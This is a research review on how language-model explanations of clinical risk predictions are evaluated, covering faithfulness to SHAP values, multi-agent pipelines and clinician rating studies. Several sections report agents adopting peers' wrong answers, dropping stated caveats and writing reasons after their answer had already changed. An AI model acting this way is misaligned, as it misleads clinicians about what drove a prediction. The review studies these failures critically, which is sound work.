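SHAP values for XGBoost are the right standard here because the explanations are supposed to describe XGBoost, but they would be the wrong one if the language model had predicted the risk itself, as in the study by Dasula and colleagues. AlMarri and colleagues measured how much the two standards can differ by comparing SHAP values for their language models with those for LightGBM, a tree-based method similar to XGBoost. On three financial tasks, the average rank correlation ranged from −0.19 to 0.15, and the SHAP values matched on the direction of a feature's effect only 55% to 60% of the time.

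The overlap score also doesn't measure whether an explanation gets the direction of a feature's effect right. An explanation that listed being 74 as *lowering* the invented patient's risk would still get credit for mentioning age. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found this kind of error in an explanation of a credit decision. They gave a language model with 2.7 billion parameters the four main features behind a predicted risk of default, along with the direction of each. In the case they audited, the model reversed three of the four directions. An overlap score would not have detected these errors because the model named the right features. This is only one case, but the model was about the size of the one Zhu and colleagues used.

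### Agreement with the predicted risk

The standalone model's explanation matched the predicted risk direction in 13 of 14 cases, and the agents' explanation did so in 11. Even if the systems differed in only two cases, the fewest that could produce this gap, both cases would favor the same system half the time by chance.

It is also unclear which result is better. The standalone model's prompt included XGBoost's probability, so the model could agree by writing reasons to fit that number. The agents explained the same risks, but the paper doesn't specify which of the four received the probability. If only the data interpreter did, the number might not have reached the synthesizer. Alternatively, the agents may have interpreted the record more independently and sometimes reached a different conclusion.

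Repeating the experiment with falsified scores would help distinguish these possibilities. If the standalone model also agreed with 13 of 14 false scores, its 92.9% agreement would mostly reflect deference. If the agents agreed with 11 of the real scores but only 4 of the false ones, their lower agreement would be an advantage, because a doctor could treat their disagreement as a warning. If they agreed with 11 of each, the extra steps would have made their explanations less consistent with the score without helping them detect false ones.

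### Guidelines, patient values and leaked outcomes

The study's clearest result is the agents' large advantage in guideline grounding, which here means that the explanation refers to clinical criteria, not that the patient's record supports it. It is unsurprising that the agents' final text mentioned guidelines, because one of the four agents had the job of applying them and its output went to the agents after it.

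Zhu and colleagues could have tested whether four agents are necessary by adding the guideline check to the single prompt, much as EviGen's scaffold guided a single model. They also need a second score that measures whether the explanation applied the guideline correctly, because a 3-billion-parameter model could easily name a real guideline and get its threshold wrong.

The agents cited the patient's own data in 12 of 14 cases (85.7%), compared with 9 (64.3%) for the standalone model. Both had low average scores for value specificity, which measures how far an explanation uses the patient's actual values, so a doctor would usually have had to look up the numbers.

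The difference in plausibility is negligible. No clinician read the explanations, so even a large difference would have shown only that one set did better on an automatic score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can't replace evaluation by critical-care experts. They also describe the agents' explanations as more readable at the bedside, but they didn't test this with readers.

**Outcome leakage** occurs when an explanation includes information about what eventually happened to the patient. This matters because a model that has been told the patient died can easily pick out the findings that pointed to death. Zhu and colleagues searched the explanations for terms such as "actual outcome", "survived", "survival" and "expired". They flagged none of the agents' explanations and one of the standalone model's 38, which they excluded from scoring.

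The paper presents this as a safety advantage for the agents, but a difference of one case is no evidence of that. The agents had no leaks in 38 explanations, but their true rate could still be as high as 9%. The one case the search flagged may not be a real leak. The prompts didn't contain the outcome, so the standalone model must have either made one up or used a flagged word without stating an outcome, as in "her chance of survival is low". A word search would also miss leaks phrased differently.

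Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents may improve the use of guidelines and patient-specific detail, but that hospitals should combine agents with a check against feature attributions. This recommendation is sensible and would apply equally to the standalone model. Their data don't support a general preference for either system.

### Giving the explainer the risk score and SHAP values

The obvious way to stop a model from guessing is to put the SHAP values in the prompt. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the quality of clinical reports. For 120 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-IV, GPT-4o interpreted the patient's risk of death and recommended examinations and treatment. It received the patient's data alone, the data with XGBoost's predicted risk, or the data with both the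 predicted risk and the SHAP values.

The researchers repeated this with a short prompt, a prompt that broke the task into detailed steps, and a series of prompts that spread those steps over a five-turn conversation. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the reports from 0 to 100 on 25 items covering qualities such as precision and completeness.

| Prompt | Patient data only | With predicted risk | With risk and SHAP values |
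|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed steps | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Adding both the risk and the SHAP values raised the average score by 1.2 to 5.3 points, and all three increases were statistically significant. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Moving from the short prompt to the five-turn conversation raised the score by about 20 points without giving the model any more information about the patient. This took only one model, so gains from breaking a task into steps don't require several agents. The choice of model mattered about as much as the prompt. In a separate comparison of eight models, all given the SHAP values and the five-turn prompt, average scores ranged from 78.0 for a Llama 4 model to 96.0 for GPT-5 mini.

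Claude's scores agreed closely with clinicians' scores on 90 earlier reports, with an intraclass correlation of 0.979, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, those reports came from all three kinds of prompt, and when reports vary widely in quality, two raters can agree almost perfectly overall and still disagree about small differences between similar reports. The check therefore supports the 1.2-point gains less strongly than the 20-point one.

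Yeh and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study and call the benefit modest. They measured the reports' quality but not whether GPT-4o represented the SHAP values correctly. They also used no falsified scores, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o would notice a wrong one.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, came closer to measuring faithfulness to the risk model. They gave a 14-billion-parameter language model the SHAP values behind a prediction of death in the hospital from acute heart failure. The features mentioned in its explanations carried 94.2% of the total weight of the important SHAP values. The result isn't directly comparable to the much lower overlap in the study by Zhu and colleagues, because an explanation that listed every feature would score 100% on this measure, whereas the overlap score penalizes extra features. A program had also written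 out the main features and their effects for the language model beforehand, so the model was unlikely to miss them.

Even with this help, the explanations gave a feature's name, value and direction all correctly only 71.8% of the time. All 30 explanations came from the same patient data, so the intervals reflect variation between runs and give little information about other patients.

A language model also rated faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The written explanations averaged 0.761, and a plain text version of the SHAP values averaged 0.753. The plain version should have scored close to 1 because it restated the attributions, although these varied slightly between runs. The same judge rated the written explanations much higher for usefulness (0.823 versus 0.502). Its ratings are poor evidence of faithfulness, though they may be informative about style.

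### A checker that has the right answers

Agents can help when one of them has something definite to check. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had one agent explain a risk model's predictions from a table of SHAP values. A second agent extracted the rank, direction and value of each feature from the explanation. A simple program compared these with the table, and the first agent corrected any errors. This would have caught the reversed directions in the credit example.

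The researchers tested it on 100 explanations, including 20 about diabetes and 20 about stroke. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of explanations with at least one error fell from 30 to 3. It fell from 5 to 1 for diabetes and from 7 to 0 for stroke.

The improvement is probably real, but somewhat overstated. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the original explanations, and the researchers started from the worst of its four runs to leave more room for improvement. Claude then rewrote the faulty explanations, so part of the gain may come from Claude being a better writer than DeepSeek-V3. The agent that guided the corrections also extracted the information for the final count, so any error it overlooked would have remained in the text without being counted.

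Adding more agents didn't help. When a critic turned the list of errors into detailed instructions for the writer, 9 faulty explanations remained instead of 3. Adding another agent to improve the flow of the text lowered the accuracy of the feature rankings on four of the five datasets. The improvement came from the comparison with the SHAP table, and a single model could use the same program to check its own explanation. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested had no such table, so none of them could have corrected a wrong guess about XGBoost.

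### Cancer reports that doctors preferred

Two other comparisons favor agents more strongly, although neither isolates the effect of dividing the work. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,174 cases of stomach, bowel and esophageal cancer from two hospitals in Shanghai. Four agents summarized the medical history, endoscopy images, radiology report and laboratory results. A fifth combined their summaries into a report with a diagnosis, evidence and a treatment plan.

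Three senior oncologists scored the reports from 1 to 5 without being told which system had written them. The agents' reports averaged 4.60, compared with 3.76 for a single model's. The largest difference was in reasoning (4.65 versus 3.48), followed by completeness of the diagnosis (4.52 versus 3.55). Leaving out the scores for structure and professional style widens the overall gap from 0.84 to 0.90, so presentation alone doesn't explain the result.

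The paper doesn't report intervals or how many cases the oncologists scored, and it describes their agreement as "strong" without a figure. The oncologists may have been able to guess which system wrote a report, since they noted that the agents' reports cited evidence across different types of data.

The single-model baseline was better than in many such studies because it used the same 32-billion-parameter model as most of the agents and was trained on the same cases. But the agents were also trained to write intermediate summaries, while the single model went directly from the raw data to the final report. The endoscopy agent was a separate vision model trained on more than 50,000 images with expert captions. The single model was a text model, and the paper doesn't explain what information it received from the images.

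Removing the endoscopy agent lowered the score from 4.60 to 4.18, a loss of half the advantage over the single model. Removing the radiology agent lowered it to 3.88, and removing the agent that read the medical history lowered it to 3.65, below the single model. These tests can't show how much the agents themselves contributed, because removing an agent also removed its information. A better test would give the final agent the raw radiology report in place of the radiology agent's summary.

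The most useful part of the system may be its rule for conflicting stage estimates. If the cancer stages estimated from endoscopy and radiology differ by more than one level, a program flags the conflict, and the final agent recommends further tests instead of choosing between them. Without the program's checks for conflicts and unsafe treatments, the average score fell to 4.35. The rule is easy to apply to separate summaries because each contains its own stage estimate. A single model could also estimate the stage from each source and apply the rule, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They report that the agents made fewer unsafe recommendations and deferred to further tests more often, but give no numbers for either.

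### Depression scores and an audit agent

Ye, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning*, used interview transcripts to predict each person's score on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that measures depression severity from 0 to 24. A perception agent listed symptoms, a knowledge agent looked up psychiatric criteria, a reasoning agent predicted the score, and an audit agent checked the result against the transcript.

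With Qwen2.5 as the base model, the four agents had an average error of 5.02 points, compared with 5.35 for a single model that answered directly. Results for other versions show where the improvement came from.

| System | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Single model, direct answer | 5.35 |
| Single model, written reasoning | 5.18 |
| Perception and reasoning agents only | 5.33 |
| Perception, reasoning and audit agents | 5.19 |
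| Perception, knowledge and reasoning agents | 5.24 |
| All four agents | 5.02 |

Asking the single model to write out its reasoning accounted for about half of the improvement. Dividing the work between a perception agent and a reasoning agent was no better than asking for a direct answer. Only the full system had a lower error than the single model with written reasoning, but a fair comparison would also have given the single model psychiatric criteria to consult and a second check of its answer.

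The paper reports a 95% interval of 4.91 to 5.14 for the four agents, which is much too narrow to reflect differences between people in a test set of only 37 interviews. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, the average would be uncertain by about 1.3 points in either direction. The interval probably describes variation between repeated runs on the same interviews.

The results for explanation quality look more impressive, with the agents winning 91.4% of comparisons on interpretability and having a 7.6% rate of unsupported claims, compared with 29.7% for direct answers. But Ye and colleagues don't identify who made these judgments, mentioning only that someone manually reviewed a subset of cases for interpretability. It is also unclear what the raters compared, because 91.4% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 37 interviews, or of three runs on all of them. The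 table with the rates of unsupported claims also lists an average error of 5.42 for direct answers, which the paper elsewhere reports for a different model, LLaMA-3.1, so the comparison may mix two base models.

The paper prints three examples of the audit agent's work, and the prediction got closer to the true score in only one of them, where the agent lowered it from 5 to 3 and the true score was 2. In another, the agent lowered the prediction from 6 to 4 when the true score was 5, so the error stayed the same size. In the third, the agent objected that the prediction of 18 was somewhat inflated but left it unchanged, and the true score was 20.

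That last case also contains an error in an evidence summary. The perception agent gave the patient the maximum score for slowed movement, citing "reported behavioral slowing". In the printed dialogue, the patient mentions tiredness, poor sleep, loss of appetite, feelings of uselessness and trouble concentrating, but not slowing. The audit agent, which was supposed to check the findings against the dialogue, accepted this one as partly supported.

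## Testing whether agents defer to each other and use the summaries

In the last of Ye and colleagues' examples, the audit agent accepted a symptom that the patient had never mentioned. It may have misread the dialogue or deferred to the perception agent, and its written verdict would look the same either way. Similarly, even tidy evidence summaries don't show whether a system's agents reached their views independently or whether the final prediction depended on what they wrote. To find out, a researcher has to rerun the agents with something changed.

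### The same agent, alone and after its peers

Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, tested independence with a paired design. An agent answers a case alone, and then answers it again after seeing one or two peers give a wrong answer. The researchers wrote the peers' messages in advance. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent gives the peers' answer. Some of that agreement is coincidence, because the agent might have made the same mistake alone, so the researchers subtract it:

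contagion = adoption rate after seeing the peers − rate of the same answer alone

Suppose an agent working alone wrongly predicts survival for 20 of 100 patients who died. After two peers predict survival, it predicts survival for 65 of the 100. The adoption rate is 65%, and the contagion is 45 percentage points.

| Test | Cases | Gave the wrong answer alone | Gave it after the peers |
|---|---|---|---|
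| Medical exam questions, one peer | 20 | 0% (by design) | 0% |
| Medical exam questions, two peers | 40 | 0% (by design) | 37.5% |
| Chest X-rays, two peers | 35 | 40–46% | 97–100% |
| Death in the hospital, two senior peers | 115 | 29% | 100% |

On the exam questions, the researchers always had the peers state a wrong answer that the agent had not given when working alone. The peers gave no reasons. With one peer, the agent adopted the wrong answer in none of 20 cases, though the true adoption rate could still be as high as 17%. With two peers, it did so in 15 of 40 cases.

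The last row is the most relevant to clinical prediction. Working alone from tables of patient data, the agent correctly predicted death or survival for 71% of the patients. But after two peers described as senior gave the wrong outcome, it agreed with them every time.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues conclude that peers have more influence in imaging than in text. But the X-ray questions had only two possible answers and the exam questions had more, which may explain part of the difference. The 35 X-rays also came from only ten patients. A larger test still supports the basic finding. On 150 X-rays that showed a medical device, the agent correctly reported the device in 143 when alone. After two supposed senior radiologists said there was no device, it gave the wrong answer for 92.

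The agent was also more likely to adopt a wrong answer stated confidently (42% of 100 cases) than one that was hedged (14%). On 120 hard exam questions, it adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time without special instructions, 37% when warned that peers may be wrong, and 12% when asked for critical review. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they can't show whether critical review also made the agent reject correct ones.

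In the paper's results, the second peer and the peers' reasons mattered about equally in persuading the agent, although the paper attributes the effect to the second peer rather than to the reasons. Two peers who gave reasons specific to the case persuaded the agent 85% of the time. Removing one peer lowered this to 73%, and so did making both peers' reasons generic. A single peer is therefore harmless only if it gives an answer without reasons.

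All the agents were versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so the rates may differ for other models.

### Why the transcript is not enough

Researchers can test whether an agent deferred to its peers by asking it the same question again without the discussion, since the transcript doesn't show what it would have answered alone. If the new answer repeatedly differs from the one it gave in the group, the discussion probably changed the agent's answer.

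Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues compared this check, which asks the agent again in private, with a language model that read only the discussion. On exam questions, the reader model detected 93% of adoptions with no false alarms. This test was easy because the agent had never given the peers' answer alone, so every agreement was an adoption. On X-rays, the agent often made the same mistake by itself, and the reader model wrongly flagged 94% of the cases without adoption. For deaths in the hospital, it wrongly flagged 79%. The private check had false-alarm rates of 11% on exam questions, 13% on X-rays and 22% on deaths. It detected only 79% of adoptions on X-rays. It detected all of them in the other two tests, but it could hardly miss any there because it repeats the comparison that defines an adoption.

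An agent may also write its reasons for changing an answer after the answer has already changed. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate general questions and interrupted each agent after it had read the others' messages but before it wrote anything. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answers that changed during debate had already reached their new value at that point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed when agents reconsidered without seeing any messages. The two other models showed the same pattern (52.4% versus 35.4%, and 48.5% versus 12.6%). When an answer changed before the agent wrote anything, the reasons it then wrote can't have caused the change, though they may repeat a peer's argument that did.

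### Tracing which message changed the answer

To test which parts of peers' messages influence an agent, Batra and colleagues removed either the stated answers or the reasoning, then measured how far the model's preference moved from its own answer toward the peers' answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answers alone multiplied the odds in favor of the peers' answer by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7.

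They also varied the description of the peer. Giving it a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Calling it a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied them by 1.0 to 2.2. Labeling a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response, without changing a word, multiplied them by 2.1 to 3.7. Trusting a good track record is reasonable, but the effect of relabeling the same text is harder to defend.

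Training on human preferences is one suspected cause of sycophancy toward users, but it can't be the only cause of deference between agents. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) compared four families of small models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Three peers argued for a wrong answer to questions the models could answer correctly. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the earlier version gave in at least as often as the assistant. In one case, the rate of giving in fell from 92.0% before training to 37.9% after. These results concern peers, so the same training could still make models more agreeable to users.

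Saying that everyone agrees can have a large effect by itself. Kumarappan and Mujoo showed Llama-3.1-8B three anonymous arguments for a wrong answer, and it adopted that answer on 35.75% of questions. Adding a closing line that all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81%. If a lead agent opens its report with "the specialists agree", that statement may therefore influence the next reader more than the specialists' arguments do.

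They also located the effect inside the model by copying its internal state from a run without peers into a run with peers, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 12 of 32 made no difference, but copying at layer 16 restored 87% of the probability the correct answer had lost. The peers' influence on the answer therefore arose mostly between those layers.

### What agreement is worth after a discussion

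Consultation among agents can make their agreement a worse guide to which answers are wrong, which matters because doctors might take agreement as a sign that a prediction is reliable. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions. Three agents answered independently, read a report that combined their analyses, and answered again. The researchers then used the amount of agreement to predict which final answers were wrong. On the English questions, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.69 before consultation to 0.54 to 0.57 after it, which is barely better than guessing.

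Agreement became a less reliable sign of a correct answer because agents often joined the majority whether or not it was right. When one agent was right and the other two were wrong, it switched to their answer in 59% to 72% of cases, about as often as a lone wrong agent switched to the right answer (63% to 78%). On the English questions, unanimous answers were correct 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, and 58% to 63% if they had first been split two to one.

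Batra and colleagues express the same loss as a number of independent voters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three voters when ρ = 0, but as only 3/2.8 = 1.07 when ρ = 0.9. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where the agents had first disagreed, the three models' teams counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. Correlation isn't harmful if all the agents end up right, but after three rounds, debate had raised accuracy by only about one point over a vote on the first answers, and it had made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than reconsidering alone did.

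### Removing, swapping or reversing a summary

Even if the agents reached their views independently, the synthesizer, which makes the final prediction, may not use their summaries. To test this, the researcher makes a counterfactual edit to one agent's summary instead of to a patient fact, and checks whether the prediction changes. The edit can remove the summary, replace it with the same agent's summary of another patient, or reverse its meaning. Removing a summary also shortens the prompt, whereas reversing it keeps the length and style almost the same.

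Suppose three agents summarize the invented 74-year-old's breathing, kidney function and metabolism. The metabolic agent writes, "Lactate fell from 4.8 to 1.6 after fluids, so treatment is working." The synthesizer, which also has the patient's record, predicts a 0.42 risk of death and cites the falling lactate as the main reason the risk isn't higher. A researcher then reverses the summary to read, "Lactate rose from 1.6 to 4.8 despite fluids, so treatment is failing."

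| What the synthesizer receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Original summaries and record | 0.42 |
| The same, in ten more runs | 0.40 to 0.44 |
| Metabolic summary reworded, same meaning | 0.43 |
| Metabolic summary reversed | 0.42 |
| Original summary, lactate deleted from the record | 0.42 |
| Reversed summary, lactate deleted from the record | 0.61 |

The last two rows show that the synthesizer can use its key summary, since reversing the summary raises the predicted risk by 0.19 when the record has no lactate values. When the record includes those values, the synthesizer apparently relies on them instead, which would explain why it seems to ignore the summary in the fourth row. Relying on the values is the right response to a false summary, but a good synthesizer would also report the contradiction. If it wrote "lactate is rising" and still predicted 0.42, its justification would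 be both ungrounded and unfaithful.

If the risk had stayed at 0.42 in the last row too, the researcher would have to check whether another agent's summary contained the same information and, if so, reverse both summaries together.

In a chain, she also has to decide whether to rerun the agents that come after the edited summary. Rerunning them measures the summary's whole effect, including its influence on later agents, while keeping their original text measures only its direct effect on the synthesizer. The test is unnecessary in some systems. In the study by Zhu, Xie and colleagues, for example, XGBoost had already set the risk, so no summary could have changed it.

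Withholding the record from the synthesizer would force it to use the summaries, but then it could not recover anything they left out. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) similarly proves that when debating agents see only one another's text, that text can't, on average, gain information about the original evidence from one round to the next. In one of Shin's fact-checking experiments, debate kept 88% of the original accuracy, but a score for how well the evidence supported the stated claims fell by 43%. A method that repeatedly returned to the evidence recovered 98% of the original score. The proof doesn't cover systems such as CAMP, where every specialist reads the patient's note.

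### Whether senior agents weigh what they receive

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, ran a swap test outside medicine. Eight models acted as the chairs who decide whether a conference accepts a research paper. Each paper had four reviews, split three to one. The researchers wrote detailed reviews for one side and vague ones for the other, then switched which side had the detailed ones. The switch should have changed some decisions if the chairs weighed the arguments, but 691 of 711 stayed the same.

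This resembles the synthesizer that predicts 0.42 whatever the metabolic summary contains, and it has the same alternative explanation. The chairs could read the paper, and the majority usually agreed with the real decision, so the chairs may have based their decisions on the paper.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the chairs three vague reviews that opposed the real decision and one detailed review that supported it. The chairs followed the vague majority on 20% of papers with Claude Opus 5 and on 71% with GLM-5.3. The average was 48%, but chairs who saw only the paper made the same choice 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 points. When there were equal numbers of vague and detailed reviews, the chairs tended to favor the detailed side, so argument quality mattered to them, but a majority could outweigh it.

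The same models also wrote reports for parliamentary committees from witnesses' evidence. They dropped both limitations the witness had stated, such as a small sample, in 20% to 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model. These rates are uncertain, because three human annotators put the loss at anywhere from 14% to 85% on a sample of the reports. In a hospital, "possible pneumonia, but the image is blurred" could similarly become "pneumonia". When the models acted as judges, a lawyer's false statement that contradicted the court record reached only 2.9% of rulings. Senior agents may therefore be better at rejecting a summary that the record contradicts than at preserving a summary's caveats.

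Listing the agent's duties in the prompt made the agent less likely to follow vague majorities (28%, down from 48%) and less likely to drop limitations (33%, down from 47%).

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a spine surgery department discussing 20 published cases. It did the opposite of a summary test, keeping the case reports and risk assessments identical in every run and changing only the instructions to the chair and its deputy. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs with no assigned personality, 93% with an autocratic personality and 2% with an avoidant one.

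Some of this was obedience, since the avoidant chair was told to prefer not operating. But instructions that described only personality traits still produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one. The chairs nearly always planned surgery eventually, so the personalities mainly affected its timing. The same summaries can evidently support very different decisions, and a doctor reading them would not know that the chair's instructions had determined whether it chose to operate now or wait.

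*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa et al., 2026) tested whether models use a summary. Thirty-four models answered 169 radiology questions, first on their own and then with a report that an agent system had compiled from a medical reference source. Every model received the same report. On average, the share of models that answered a question correctly rose from 74% to 81%, and weaker models gained the most. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54% to 76%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 85% to 88%.

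The report clearly influenced the models' answers. Agreement increased around a correct answer on 95 questions and around a wrong one on 11. In the worst case, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points. The models improved individually, but their most common answer was correct on 149 questions with the report, compared with 153 without it. Farajiamiri and colleagues didn't test reversed reports, which would have shown whether the models followed a report even when it contradicted their own knowledge.

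### Ways to reduce deference

Designers of multi-agent systems can reply that they can avoid these failures by collecting each agent's answer before the agents talk, using different models, and recording dissent.

**Independent first answers** have the best support. Nguyen and colleagues found that when a system consulted only on questions where its three first answers disagreed, its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of full consultation. It needed 4.5 to 7 model calls per question instead of nine. When the first answers split two to one, consultation did not reliably improve on the majority answer.

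A correct first answer helps only if the system then selects it. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 2,450 medical questions, each with several independent first answers. When a wrong answer outnumbered the correct one, a committee that could see who had written what chose the popular error 73.25% of the time. An anonymous board of arguments did so 59.61% of the time, so hiding the sources may help. A simple vote would have chosen the popular error every time, so both methods recovered some correct answers. They must also have rejected some correct majority answers, because their overall accuracy was only about one point above that of a vote (42.20% and 41.89%, compared with 41.06%).

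Different models make different mistakes, but they can still defer to each other. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formed teams of three agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. On rare diseases, the mixed team ranked the correct diagnosis first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the best team built from one model and 37.6% for the best model alone. On 165 complex case reports, it beat the best single-model team by one case (0.6 points). The agents spoke in turn after reading the earlier messages, so the results don't show whether the mixed team did better because it had broader knowledge or because its agents deferred less.

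Nguyen and colleagues recorded the agents' first answers, so they could separate independent agreement from deference. On their Vietnamese questions, a team of three different models was unanimous before consultation 39.6% of the time, compared with 72.3% for three copies of one model, so the different models started out more independent. But after they read the combined report, their agreement also became much less useful for detecting errors.

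A dissenting agent can protect others from a wrong majority. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced one of three wrong peers with a correct one, the model gave in 5.25% of the time, down from 75.75%. The effect depends on how the messages are presented to the model. With three wrong peers and one correct one, the model gave in on 12.75% of questions when the messages appeared as a user's text, and on 60.25% when they appeared as its own earlier responses. Stating the correct answer without arguing for it provided 80% to 90% of the benefit.

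In a real discussion, however, the dissenter may give in first, as most correct dissenters did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. The system therefore has to record each agent's answer before the discussion and show it to the doctor alongside the final one. Suppose a hospital uses the Qwen3-32B system from that experiment and refers the 20% of questions with the least agreement to a doctor. If it measures agreement after the discussion, 15.5% of the remaining answers are wrong, only slightly below the 16.7% without any referrals. If it measures agreement before the discussion, 10.2% are wrong.

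## What clinicians' ratings show and what they miss

Rerunning a system with altered inputs takes technical access and many model calls, so researchers more often ask clinicians to rate its justifications. Ratings directly show whether doctors find a justification convincing, and raters who have the patient's record can also catch unsupported claims. But raters can't tell what led the system to its prediction, and a justification they rate highly may still lead to worse decisions.

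### How to run a rating study

What a study can measure depends mostly on what the raters see.

| The clinician sees | The ratings can measure |
|---|---|
| The justification alone | Plausibility |
| The justification and the record | Plausibility, grounding and omissions |
| The justification, the record and the true outcome | The same, but hindsight may affect the scores |

None of these designs measures faithfulness, because even a clinician with the full record can't see which findings the model used.

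The raters should be people who would use the justification at work. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople trusted three models about equally, although physicians rated one as clearly more accurate. EviGen's pilot could measure only plausibility because its raters were medical students who had no access to the records. Each case also needs at least two raters working independently. VERDICT's comparison relied on one clinician, so it couldn't measure agreement between raters.

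Raters shouldn't know which system wrote a text, and they should score it before they learn the patient's outcome. They should rate accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, because fluent writing can make up for a false laboratory value in a single quality score. Defining the points on the scale also helps, for instance by reserving an accuracy score of 5 for texts in which every cited finding is in the record.

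Agreement statistics such as kappa need some care when most scores are high. Suppose two clinicians each accept 90% of the justifications. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, then

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

This kappa is low for two raters who disagreed on only 12 cases in 100, so a study should also report the raw agreement.

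The sample must include enough wrong predictions with fluent reasons, and the study must report their scores separately. If 90 correct predictions average 4.3 and 10 wrong ones average 4.2, the overall average of 4.29 looks excellent even though the raters could hardly tell the two groups apart. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) shows how much the gap between the groups depends on what raters are asked to score. Two models' factuality scores were often near the maximum whether or not the diagnosis was right, but specificity scores did separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. On hospital cases, MedGemma averaged 4.1 to 4.3 for specificity when it was right and 1.1 to 1.2 when it was wrong.

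### High scores for wrong predictions

In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians in internal and critical care medicine to score the reasons that leading language models gave for their predictions. They drew 25 cases at random for each of four tasks and used the best model for each task. The clinicians saw the record, the model's full output and the true outcome. The table gives the clinicians' average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

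| Prediction and data | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from measurements | 3.41 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Readmission, from measurements | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Death, from the discharge summary | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Readmission, from the discharge summary | 2.80 | 3.93 | 3.13 |

Scores were highest for predicting death from discharge summaries, the task that required the least forecasting. Hospitals write these summaries after the outcome, and although the researchers removed words such as "expired", they acknowledge that the remaining text can still reveal it. Scores were lowest for predicting readmission from the same kind of summary, which is a real forecast.

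In the error analysis, 60 of the 100 cases were false positives, in which the model predicted a death or readmission that did not happen. Only 16 patients had the outcome, but the models predicted it for 75. Among the 60 false positives, the clinicians marked a factual error in 17, unwarranted confidence in 8 and an important omission in 2. Although they knew the outcomes, they marked none of these faults in the reasons given for at least 33 of the false positives.

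Some of those reasons may have been sound, since a patient can be at high risk and survive. But the models flagged 60 of the 84 patients who did not have the outcome. Unless the cutoff was very low, the models must often have overstated the risk, and the written reasons seldom gave the clinicians grounds to object.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that flawed logic is typical of false negatives, but their sample contained only one false negative. The agreement figures are hard to interpret too. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. Kappa requires several ratings of the same case, but five clinicians scoring 20 cases each would produce only one rating for each of the 100 cases. The paper doesn't explain how the clinicians' cases overlapped.

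### The explanations clinicians prefer

Instead of scoring one kind of explanation, clinicians can choose among several. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 of them, of whom 25 were nurses and 3 were physicians. A conventional text model had predicted death in the hospital from intensive-care admission notes. The clinicians saw four kinds of explanation for its predictions:

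- LIME highlighted the words that affected the prediction most.
- Attention highlighting marked the words to which the model gave the most internal weight.
- Patient retrieval showed the three most similar earlier patients with the predicted outcome.
- GPT-4 wrote three reasons for the prediction and three against it.

Fifteen clinicians liked GPT-4's reasons best, and 12 preferred LIME. None ranked attention highlighting first, and 21 complained that it marked irrelevant words, such as "of" and "with". Eighteen clinicians agreed that written reasons increased their confidence, and 12 said the same of LIME.

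This order has little to do with faithfulness. GPT-4's explanations were guesses about why the text model made its predictions, like the language models' explanations of XGBoost's scores. LIME at least tests the model by changing its input. Attention weights come from inside the model. They are an imperfect guide to what influenced a prediction, but a highlighted "of" might show that the model was relying on something meaningless. A clinician who dislikes such a highlight may be objecting to how the model actually behaves.

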